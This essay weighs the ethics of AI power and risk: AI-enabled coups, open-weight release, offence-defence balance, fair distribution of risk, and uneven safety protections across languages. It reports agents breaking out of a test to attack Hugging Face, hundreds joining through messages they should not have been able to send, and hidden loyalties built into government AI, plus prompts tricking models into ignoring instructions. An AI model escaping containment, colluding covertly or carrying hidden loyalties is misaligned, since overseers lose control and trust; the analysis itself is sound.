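The number of agents matters because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. A thousand agents can try a thousand approaches at once, and contests between people may become contests between networks of agents that work too fast for anyone to follow.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace them with AI agents wouldn't need their consent. Someone might make a government's AI systems openly loyal to one person, or hide that loyalty in systems that pass it on to the successors they design. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, hacking and weapons design. In any of these ways, a small group could seize power even in an established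 democracy.

Giving everyone an agent wouldn't necessarily prevent domination. Sharp and colleagues expect people with the fewest alternatives to rely most heavily on their agents, which leaves them more exposed when a service gets worse or stops. If everyone in Brune used the same free agent, they would have equal access to it, but they would all depend on the company that ran it.

### Does mutual fear keep the peace?

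Thomas Hobbes thought equal power was a cause of war. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by secret plotting or with the help of others. If two people without a government want the same field, both can hope to win it, so neither gives way. Each also knows that the other could kill him, which gives even a peaceful person a reason to strike first. Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign strong enough to keep them in order.

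Kenneth Waltz drew nearly the opposite conclusion about states with nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that governments start conventional wars because they can hope to win with bearable losses. They can't hope for that against an enemy with even a few warheads that would survive a first strike. A weak state can therefore deter a strong one without matching its arsenal. Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to a rapid spread or none.

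Hobbes and Waltz disagree largely because they assume different things about what a first strike can achieve. Hobbes's farmer can end the danger by killing his rival while the rival sleeps, but Waltz's government can't end it by striking first if some of the other side's missiles are at sea.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in the 1990s, doubted that real armed forces would behave as the theory requires. They follow routines, protect their budgets and hide their mistakes, and they may leave weapons where an enemy could destroy them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he describes an incident during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off.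 The pilots were already moving when an officer stopped them.

Waltz replied that scares like this had never led to a nuclear war and that states with small arsenals would guard them carefully. But the absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence than it seems. Countries have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years since 1945. Even if each country had a 0.1% chance of using them in any given year, there would be about a 61% chance that none did in all that time.

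Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked, and the attacker to have something to lose. A government usually has cities and an army that an enemy can find. Someone who releases a virus may never be identified, or may not care about retaliation. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but thought this standoff less miserable than war among individuals, because the kings' subjects could still get on with their work. Waltz's argument therefore gives some support to letting Brune's government have the model, but very little to giving each resident a copy.

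### Giving superintelligence to everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to go much further than Waltz. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that no single superintelligence, meaning an AI beyond human ability, could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He thinks safety depends on a balance of power in which many people have superintelligent agents that compete with and check one another. He had set out his view more briefly in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarised in July.

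He offers two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems. He concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

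Meta released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model at the same time. Meta also said it would release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) calls that model Meta's most advanced on the market.

Zuckerberg's plan would distribute AI widely but unequally. Billions of people would get free versions, but anyone who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. A rich litigant could then run a thousand copies of an AI lawyer while her opponent runs only one. He also says society must make sure that defenders such as the police and armed forces always have more power than criminals, in some cases by giving them better models. He wants the US government to see new models before they are finished, and he supports export controls that slow foreign developers.

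Users would also depend on Meta. The company is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but as the technology newsletter Sources pointed out, Zuckerberg's special shares let him effectively decide who sits on the board. Users would still be dominated in Pettit's sense, because Zuckerberg could replace the directors who are meant to check him. Open weights reduce this dependence, at least for people with enough computing power to run them, because Meta can't take back a copy.

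David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes the main objection in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Strategists spent careers working out how two nuclear superpowers could avoid war, and he sees no reason to expect 8.3 billion people with superintelligence to settle into a stable balance. Even if they eventually did, terrible damage could come first.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why wide access to a technology could be dangerous even if most people would never misuse it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. A few people would do it, and they could destroy many cities. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating.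 He doesn't claim to know that AI is such a technology.

Bostrom's possible remedies include surveillance that could catch almost anyone preparing an attack, and effective global government. He recognises that both could help a tyrant. John Locke similarly objected to absolute rulers in the seventeenth century, saying it was foolish to escape polecats and foxes by letting lions eat you. Zuckerberg likewise says that restricting what individuals can do leads to unchecked, centralised power.

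Wroe thinks this is a false choice because elected governments can regulate access without keeping the technology for themselves. That's a fair reply, but it depends on whether a government with much better AI than anyone else would still face courts, elections and rival centres of power.

### When defence catches up

The disagreement about open models depends partly on the *balance of offence and defence*, or how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it. So Zuckerberg's claim about hacking can be right in some conditions but not others.

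In a hypothetical case, an attacker and a defender use equally good models to search a program with 100 flaws. Each has the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If both find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use on average (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If both find half, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 when both find 90%, and to about 1 when both find 99%.

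Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). It suggests that Wroe could be right about the next few years and Zuckerberg about the long run. Giving both sides the same model might help the defender sooner, because they would tend to find the same flaws and the defender could search first.

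A software repair protects users only if they install it. If attackers and defenders each find 99 of 100 flaws, but users install only half the repairs, attackers can still exploit about 50. A hospital with no staff free to update its X-ray software would be worse off than when tools for finding flaws were poor.

Defence looks harder in biology than in software. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, but a vaccine has to be given to each person, while a virus copies itself. Wroe says that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy, which isn't quite right. Zuckerberg still wants wide access to scientific tools, but he also wants developers to reduce the biological risks of their models and governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused major harm with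 them, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. That history offers little reassurance if people have mostly been held back by a lack of skill that the model would now provide.

### How many holders are best?

A simple model shows how wider access to a dangerous capability can raise the risk of misuse while lowering the risk of domination. Suppose *N* independent organisations have the capability, and each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given period. The chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. Suppose also that the chance of someone using it to dominate everyone else is 20% divided by *N*, because each extra holder makes it harder for any one of them to succeed.

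These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, and the risk of domination might not fall in this way at all.

| Holders (*N*) | Misuse | Domination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% | about 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | about 3% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 1.4% | about 2.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.2% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.02% | about 63% |

The sum of the misuse and domination risks is lowest at 14 holders. For small risks, the misuse risk is roughly *pN*, where *N* is the number of holders and *p* is each holder's chance of misuse. The domination risk is *d*/*N*, where *d* is the risk with a single holder. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at *N* = √(*d*/*p*), which here is √200, or about 14.

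Increasing the number of holders from one to ten removes most of the risk, but increasing it to a hundred brings much of it back. Davidson and colleagues reach a similar view without numbers. They strongly recommend against letting only one actor have a dangerous capability, but also think some capabilities, such as designing weapons, are too dangerous to make public.

They also warn that if nobody is allowed to have it, someone could get around the safeguards in secret and become the only holder, which is the worst case for domination. With the numbers above, a ban that carried no other risk would be better than 14 holders only if it had less than about a 14% chance of leaving one secret holder.

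Different assumptions change the best number:

| Change to the model | Best *N* |
|---|---|
| Defences stop nine attacks in ten | 45 |
| An attack is four times as bad as domination | 7 |
| Domination is four times as bad as an attack | 29 |
| The holders always act as two blocs | 2 |

Better defence allows more holders because each one is less dangerous. Zuckerberg in effect makes a bolder claim, that defence improves as more people have the capability. If each holder's chance of a successful attack fell in inverse proportion to the number of holders, *N*, the total risk of misuse would stay near 0.1% however many there were, and it would be best to include everyone. If it fell only in inverse proportion to the square root of *N*, the best number of holders would be about 54. So Zuckerberg has to show that wide access improves defence fast enough to make up for the extra attackers.

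Someone who thinks a dictator with AI could stay in power forever will want more users and states to have access to it than someone who mainly fears a pandemic that kills most people.

Holders may also not be independent. If ten holders belong to two alliances, only two powers can check each other, so the risk of domination is 10% rather than 2%. The other eight holders add to the risk of misuse without reducing the risk of domination. Misuse could be correlated too. If a hidden fault made all holders attack together or not at all, the chance of any attack would be 0.1% even with a hundred holders, but all hundred would attack at once.

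The model also assumes that all holders are equally strong. Giving a billion people last year's AI does little to restrain a company with a far better system, and it still adds to the risk of misuse. The company's lead might be only a few months, but that could become decisive once AI takes over AI research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that happens, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did before. Zuckerberg accepts that a system that kept improving itself could end up more powerful than everyone else combined, but he suggests that several developers could reach that point together and keep most of their computing power under human direction. Even on his account, people would need protection from a few companies of similar strength as well as from their own agents.

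Open release is far outside the range of the first table. If a million people held a model, keeping the total risk of a disaster through misuse at 1% would require each holder to have only about a one in 100 million chance of causing one. That is plausible for a model that translates letters, but hard to believe for one that makes it easy to design a pandemic virus.

### What is known about the two risks

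People have already misused freely available models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of abuse in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Offenders appeared to have further trained freely available models on such material. Criminals could also use these models in ransomware. PromptLock, a prototype built by researchers at New York University and found by the security company ESET in August 2025, used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write its own attack code.

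Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. But Anthropic could at least see what the hackers were doing and close their accounts.

*p* is very hard to estimate for open models because no provider sees how people use them. Researchers don't know how many people run a given model or what they ask it, and they can't easily tell whether an attacker would have managed without it. People are known to commit crimes with open models, but those cases provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

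There is also little evidence on whether wide access helps defenders. Zuckerberg points to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says that companies handling such incidents have used open models to repair their systems. OpenAI's own agents carried out that attack in July 2026 after breaking out of a test, so the company's decision to keep its best weights private didn't prevent it. The attack also shows that many agents can misbehave together. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in after exchanging messages that they weren't supposed to be able to send. But these agents all belonged to one company, so the case doesn't show how the agents of a thousand separate users would behave.

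There is even less evidence about *d*. No known coup has succeeded because of AI, and Davidson and colleagues say the risks they describe depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025. They do offer evidence that AI development was concentrated at the time. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and companies were using new models internally for months before releasing them.

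Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year, which makes it easier for others to catch up with the leading AI projects. They also count more than twenty groups that trained some of the most expensive models after 2020, up from four in the two decades before. They still expect the number of leading projects to shrink, because the cost of staying at the front is rising by about 2.5 times a year. These trends don't measure how likely the people in charge of a leading project would be to seize power if they could.

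### Sharing control without sharing copies

In the model, every holder can use the capability alone, but two people could instead share control of a single copy. If each has a 0.1% chance of wanting to misuse it and either can act alone, the risk of misuse is about 0.2%. If both must agree and their motives are independent, the risk falls to one in a million. Neither could use it to dominate the other, though either could block a use that both their countries needed.

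Davidson and colleagues suggest that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and that more than one branch of government should oversee military research with AI. They would give auditors and employees access to the models that do AI research, so that a chief executive can't secretly make the next model loyal to himself. They would share AI for strategy much more widely, because most people could do less harm with it and because it is more dangerous when only one side has it.

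For Brune, this could mean that Arvel runs the model but can't change what it is used for without approval from inspectors from both countries. Brune would have no more copies than before, but its ministers would have less reason to watch what they said. A relational egalitarian should welcome that, because it changes who has to answer to whom. But it would work only if Arvel couldn't expel the inspectors at will. Brune would need leverage over Arvel, such as supplying a part that Arvel's data centres can't run without.

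## Does fairness about risk mean spreading harm more evenly?

Inspectors from Arvel and Brune could jointly control a model that designs pathogens, but they couldn't rule out a laboratory accident. Someone would still have to decide where to put the laboratory, and its location would affect who caught the virus first if it escaped. People often say that such risks should be shared fairly, which could mean either that everyone should have the same chance of harm or that nobody should end up worse off than anyone else. These two aims sometimes require opposite policies.

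### Equal chances and equal outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared giving a prize to one of two people with tossing a coin for it. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) presents the case with Ann, Bob and a prize worth 4 points of well-being. If Ann gets the prize outright, she has 4 and Bob has 0. If a coin decides, one of them still ends up with 4 and the other with 0, but before the toss each can expect 2 on average.

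Diamond thought the toss was better. A utilitarian is indifferent, since the total is 4 either way. Someone who cares only about equality of outcomes is also indifferent, because the final gap is the same. A person who prefers the toss has to care about equality of chances, or count a fair chance as part of the outcome.

Parfit imagines that Jack and Jill have diseases that will kill them at 40, and that doctors can cure only one of them, who will then live to 80. He thinks the doctors have some reason to toss a coin if there is time, and that they couldn't reasonably refuse Jill if she asked for an equal chance.

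Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, distinguish two reasons a coin toss might be fairer. One is that it stops the doctors from favouring a friend. The other is that a chance of a cure is itself valuable, and the toss divides that chance equally. If only the first is right, doctors everyone knows to be impartial don't need a coin.

The second explanation raises a puzzle, because once Ann has won, Bob's chance is back to zero and another toss would make their chances equal again. Fleurbaey cites the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who reply that chances need to be equal only at a relevant time, so nobody owes Bob another chance once he has had his.

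### Three ways to put a hundred people at risk

Suppose 100 heart patients need implants, and a hospital can choose among three AI systems to control the devices. The first works for everyone except Clara, who will die because the system will misread her rare condition. The second is trained separately for each patient, and each version has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. The third is the same for everyone and has a 1% chance of a flaw that would kill all 100 patients on the same day.

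On average, one patient dies under each system. We can compare how unequal the outcomes are by counting the pairs of patients in which one lives and the other dies.

| | Each patient's chance of dying | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that all die | Average number of unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara dies | 100% for Clara, 0% for the rest | 0% | 0% | 99 |
| Separate systems | 1% | about 37% | practically 0% | about 98 |
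| One shared system | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0 |

Someone who cares only about equal chances will reject the first system but has no preference between the other two. Someone who cares only about equal outcomes will choose the shared system, because it leaves either everyone alive or everyone dead. A prioritarian who looks only at outcomes has no preference among the three, because she thinks a patient's death is equally bad however many others die, and each system causes one death on average.

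The hospital could also have a system that was certain to kill exactly one patient, chosen at random. Everyone would then have a 1% chance of dying. So equal chances don't have to come with a risk of catastrophe, but they often do.

### Keeney's result

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney examined this conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one person has a 20% chance of dying and another has none. A policy that moves half of the risk to the second person gives each a 10% chance. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but if the risks are independent, the chance that both die rises from 0 to 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

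The same thing happens with other numbers. If two people face independent risks of death *p* and *q*, the chance that both die is *pq*. When *p* + *q* is fixed, *pq* rises as the risks become more equal. The chance that nobody dies also rises, from 80% to 81% in this example, while the chance of exactly one death falls from 20% to 18%. Preferring equal risks therefore means preferring a gamble between no deaths and two deaths over a single death. Someone who is averse to catastrophes has the opposite preference.

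The result depends on the risks being independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) studies dependent risks. If each of two people has a 10% chance of dying and the correlation between their risks is *ρ*, the chance that both die is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks (20% and 0%) | 80% | 20% | 0% |
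| Equal risks, never both at once (*ρ* = −1/9) | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Equal and independent risks (*ρ* = 0) | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Equal risks, always both at once (*ρ* = 1) | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The conflict disappears in the second row, but it is hard to think of many technologies where one failure makes another less likely. Bernard and colleagues give hurricanes, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents as examples of risks that people face together. AI risks may often be of this kind, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect everyone who relies on it. If a government makes risks more equal by giving every hospital the same system, it probably also raises the correlation between failures, and both changes make a catastrophe more likely.

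Keeney also assumed that a planner scores policies only by the number of deaths. Such a planner can't distinguish Clara's death from the death of a patient chosen at random, so a planner who prefers separate systems to killing Clara must also prefer them to the random death. In the study in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), people chose between the certain death of one unidentified person and independent risks for everyone. Most were averse to catastrophe, a preference that Keeney's analysis links to choosing the certain death.

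Those people could consistently object to killing Clara, because naming the victim is unfair to her in a way that drawing lots isn't, but they can't express that objection as a score based on the number of deaths. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Robert Winkler describe a model that scores the fairness of the process, the equality of the outcome and the loss of life separately. This removes the inconsistency, but the planner still has to decide how many extra deaths a fairer process is worth.

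### Choosing before anyone knows who will lose

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first will leave both boys with considerably impaired sight and a well-being of 0.8 each. The second will leave one boy with perfect sight and a well-being of 1, and the other with a severe impairment and a well-being of 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight.

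On average, the risky medicine gives each boy 0.825, so it is the better bet for both. According to a principle that economists call *ex ante Pareto*, Teresa should choose whatever is the better bet for everyone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that she should choose the other medicine. They assume that she cares enough about the worse off to prefer 0.8 for both boys if she knew which of them would otherwise end up at 0.65. Their argument runs as follows:

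1. If Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake.
2. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose it for Adam's sake.
3. One of them will be the lucky one.
4. So she should choose the equal medicine now, since she knows what she would choose with full information.

The boys have the same interest in the risky medicine only because nobody knows who will lose. If each had a guardian who knew, the loser's guardian would object. That is a reason to give both boys the worse bet, though doing so may seem odd.

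The argument depends on how much Teresa cares about the worse off. If she added the square roots of the boys' well-being, the risky medicine would score 1.81 and the equal one 1.79, so she would choose the risky medicine even if she knew who would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that ending up at 0.65 may be less unfair to a boy who had a fair chance in a lottery. If so, Teresa should include that in her description of the outcome before she compares the medicines.

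Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to breast cancer screening. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine screening for women in their forties. It judged that the harms of testing would leave each woman slightly worse off on average, although screening would save some from an early death. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also consider how badly off the unlucky women will be. A safety check on a medical chatbot might raise the same issue if it made every answer slightly less useful but prevented a few fatal mistakes.

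### Is one person's gamble different?

Suppose instead that only one person is affected. Tom is unconscious, and his doctors think he is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10, or very well off, at 80. One treatment would help only if he is badly off, raising him from 10 to 20. The other would help only if he is well off, raising him from 80 to 91. The second treatment has a slightly higher expected gain, 5.5 points against 5, but a prioritarian would choose the first because prioritarians give more weight to gains when a person is worse off.

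Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to this reasoning. When only Tom's interests are at stake, they think it reasonable to do what is best for him on average. If he ends up badly off, the doctors can say that they took the gamble for his sake. They couldn't say that if they had passed over Tom to help Ted, who was already well off, because Tom never had a chance of getting Ted's benefit. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, prioritarians miss this difference and so ignore that people live separate lives.

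Parfit replies with a case in which either Tom or Ted is badly off and the other is well off, but nobody knows which. Tom's prospects are the same as when he was the only patient. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help whoever is badly off in this case, so Parfit asks why Tom could justifiably complain if the doctors gambled here, but not when he was the only patient.

The principle of full information suggests that the two cases are different. With two people, the doctors would help whichever one was badly off, but with Tom alone, learning that he was well off would change their decision. This difference doesn't prove that doctors should always do what is best for Tom on average.

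Parfit has a better reply to that further claim. People can take risks with their own lives that others shouldn't take for them, so doctors might reasonably be cautious with an unconscious patient. But if the patient is awake and prefers the gamble, Parfit thinks the doctors should respect his choice.

He also argues that prioritarians can explain why it matters whether a risk falls on one person or two. Suppose one treatment gives Jack an equal chance of living to 90 or to 60, instead of living to 70 for certain, while Jill would live to 70. Jack's life expectancy rises to 75. A second treatment gives Jill an equal chance of living to 90 or to 70, but gives Jack an equal chance of living to 70 or to 60. Her life expectancy is then 80 and his is only 65. Their combined life expectancy is the same under both treatments, but a prioritarian who gives extra weight to people with poor prospects,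 as well as to those who turn out badly off, has a reason to object more to the second.

This answers the objection but complicates prioritarianism, since a prioritarian now has to weigh people's prospects against how their lives turn out. Thomas Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) concedes less. It argues that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible way to respect the separateness of persons. Porter accepts that prioritarianism may overlook the unity of one person's life, but he argues that this doesn't clearly count against it as a view about distributive justice.

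Parfit also tests the two views by comparing two worlds without inequality. In one, fifteen people are in agony for a hundred years each. In the other, a billion people are in agony for one minute each, which adds up to slightly more suffering. The first world seems clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain why, but egalitarians can't do so by appealing to inequality. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could* (O'Brien, 2026) discusses another case, found by Otsuka himself, that prioritarians can explain and egalitarians seemingly can't.

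Fleurbaey proposes a compromise, which is to find the equal level of well-being that would be just as good as each possible outcome, and then average those levels, weighted by probability. Suppose two people can each have 4.5 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of putting both at 9 or both at 1. The gamble scores 5, so they should take it. If the gamble instead always puts one of them at 9 and the other at 1, the outcome is as good as 4 for both under the square-root formula, so they should refuse it. People can therefore take risks for a better average when they will share the result, but they need a stronger reason when some will end up worse off than others.

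If life is worth 1 and death 0, the same rule gives the heart patients' shared system a score of 0.99, while killing Clara and using separate systems each score about 0.98. So a fairly careful attempt to combine equality with respect for people's prospects gives its highest score to the system that might kill everyone at once.

### Is it worse when people die together?

The economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that all will die. Each person's risk is the same either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together, since that nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

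The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a different view of larger disasters. He compared a certainty of 200 deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. Each amounts to 200 expected deaths. He would prioritize preventing the third, because losing 200 million people would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss both examples and list 19 survey results on choices of this kind. In 13, people mostly preferred the riskier option, which had a chance of no deaths and a chance of many. Three found the opposite and three were mixed. These surveys are weak evidence about extreme AI risks, since most concern fewer than 1,000 deaths and nobody's life depended on the answers. Wording also affects people's choices. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem,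 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophes seem especially bad mainly because they might prevent later generations from existing. If eight billion people each had an independent 1% risk of death, about 80 million would almost certainly die. If they all shared a single 1% risk, there would be a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of human extinction. The expected number of deaths among people alive today is the same in both cases, but only the shared risk could prevent all later generations from existing. A person can therefore think the shared risk is much worse without thinking a death is worse when others die too.

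Extinction would also end inequality, but deontic and relational egalitarians don't have to see anything good in that. Deontic egalitarians object to injustice, and killing everyone would be a very great injustice. Relational egalitarians want people to live together as equals, which is impossible if no one is alive.

For telic egalitarians, how extinction affects inequality depends on whom they compare. If they compare people across all of history, as in Parfit's Stone Age example, extinction wouldn't remove any existing inequality between people's lives. It would add some, because the last generation would die younger than most of their parents. But it would also prevent inequality among people who would otherwise have been born, and a telic egalitarian has to count that in extinction's favour.

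She can reply that anyone who thinks toothache is bad must also admit that extinction would end it. This seems a fair reply to the charge that her view is monstrous, because she can still think the loss of every future life matters vastly more. But it won't persuade someone who doubts that inequality is bad in the way toothache is.

### Who carries the risk and who gains?

In the examples so far, everyone at risk has also stood to gain. The heart patients all need implants, and Adam and Bill both need medicine. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney points out that with projects such as power plants, a small group often bears the risk while others receive the benefits. A model that can design pathogens might do the reverse, bringing large profits to a few people and some danger to everyone. A patient whose hospital closes after a ransomware attack may never have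 used AI.

One response is to require consent. A company's customers can agree to its terms, but they can't agree on behalf of the people whom an escaped virus would infect. Requiring consent from all of those people would give each of them a veto, and the same rule would forbid driving, which also puts people at risk without their consent. Consent can also be too easy to get. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a World Bank figure that one in ten people live on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Someone that poor might accept a serious risk for a week's income, and her agreement wouldn't show that the bargain was fair.

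A company could instead appeal to hypothetical consent, saying that people would have agreed to the risk if they had had an equal chance of being anyone, including one of the winners. Parfit thinks this is a poor reply to someone who bears a great burden so that many better-off people can each gain a little. She isn't behind a veil of ignorance, and she can object as the person she actually is.

*Compensation* doesn't require everyone's agreement. Suppose a company's new system exposes a million people to a one in 100,000 risk of death, so ten of them die on average. The company could pay everyone $50 in advance or pay $5 million to the family of each person who dies. Either way, it would expect to pay $50 million. Paying in advance treats everyone's risk alike, while paying afterwards sends the money to the families who have lost someone, but neither compensates the dead for what they lost.

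Payment afterwards works much less well when the risk is shared. Suppose the system has a one in 100,000 chance of killing all million people at once. If that happened, the company would owe $5 trillion. A company with assets of $1 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Its expected bill is therefore only $10,000, which gives it little reason to make the system safer. Insurance would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

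The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving may pass this test. Each driver endangers the others, but each also gains from driving without having to negotiate with everyone else on the road.

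Hansson's condition combines two claims that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat separately in their discussion of AI, a claim to benefit and a claim to have the risks controlled. If Arvel runs a model that endangers both countries and keeps the medicines, people in Brune fall from 5 to 3, and the arrangement does not meet the condition. If Arvel shares the medicines, people in Brune rise to 6, and the arrangement might meet it. But the condition applies to each person. If half of Brune's people live too far from a clinic to get the medicines, they still fall to 3, and the arrangement fails whatever the national average is.

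Much depends on how broadly the system is defined. If it includes all modern technology, a company could defend almost any release, because nearly everyone gains something from technologies such as antibiotics and electricity. Few releases will pass if each has to benefit everyone it endangers. It seems more reasonable to group risks that the same people could accept or refuse together, such as those from all the medical uses of one model. Even then, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that people have rights against certain harms, such as political persecution, and that these rights restrict how anyone may use a technology, however useful it is.

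Hansson's condition is particularly hard to meet when everyone faces the same risk but not everyone benefits. Suppose a model could design a cancer drug, but work on it had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone. For a patient whose chance of surviving the next five years would rise from 5% to 60%, the risk is clearly worth taking. Equal exposure doesn't make the arrangement fair to a healthy child who will never need the drug, because the child would face the same 1% chance of dying without any benefit.

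## Are safety protections evenly spread, and should they be?

A model's danger to a child or a cancer patient depends partly on its safeguards, which may work better for some people than for others. Suppose a company offers a chatbot in English and Kiswahili. A mother asks it how much painkiller she can give her baby, and a man asks it how to poison his neighbour. A safeguard that stops the chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose to the mother protects a *user*, while one that stops it from helping the man protects a *third party*, the neighbour, who may never have used a chatbot.

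A gap in protection between languages can be an inequality among users or a weakness that everybody shares. If the dose safeguard works badly in Kiswahili, Kiswahili-speaking families suffer while English speakers are as safe as before. But if the poison safeguard has the same gap, speakers of any language could be victims.

### Gaps between languages

Most research on safeguards focuses on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 on the safety of large language models, the kind behind chatbots. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published technical reports. Twenty of the models handled many languages, but only five of the reports described safety work in more than one, though developers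 may do more than they report. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites another 2025 survey, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

Safety protections are especially hard to assess in African languages. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), earlier reviews grouped these languages with other "low-resource" languages, which have little training text. Reviews of that kind don't show how well a model protects speakers of a particular language, such as Hausa or Amharic.

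These counts show what researchers study, not how often safeguards fail. The best evidence from governments on failure rates is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is a group of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models. Its members gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and some tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

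On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The rate was slightly lower in most other languages than in English, but always within about 10–15% of the English rate. So which model people used mattered about as much as which language they spoke. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category.

Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of these prompts acceptably, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training text. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14% lower.

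The network calls these results indicative, and they are not strong evidence about current models. Both models were old by the time the report came out, most languages had few reviewers, and the results come from a single run. Some languages were also covered by only part of the test. For Cantonese, Canada's institute translated about 150 prompts, none about violent crime.

The tests may also miss some failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks measure safety by whether a model refuses. If the mother believes her baby needs a double dose and the chatbot agrees with her, a test that counts refusals may not register the danger. In languages that a model writes badly, researchers may struggle to tell an unsafe answer from a garbled one.

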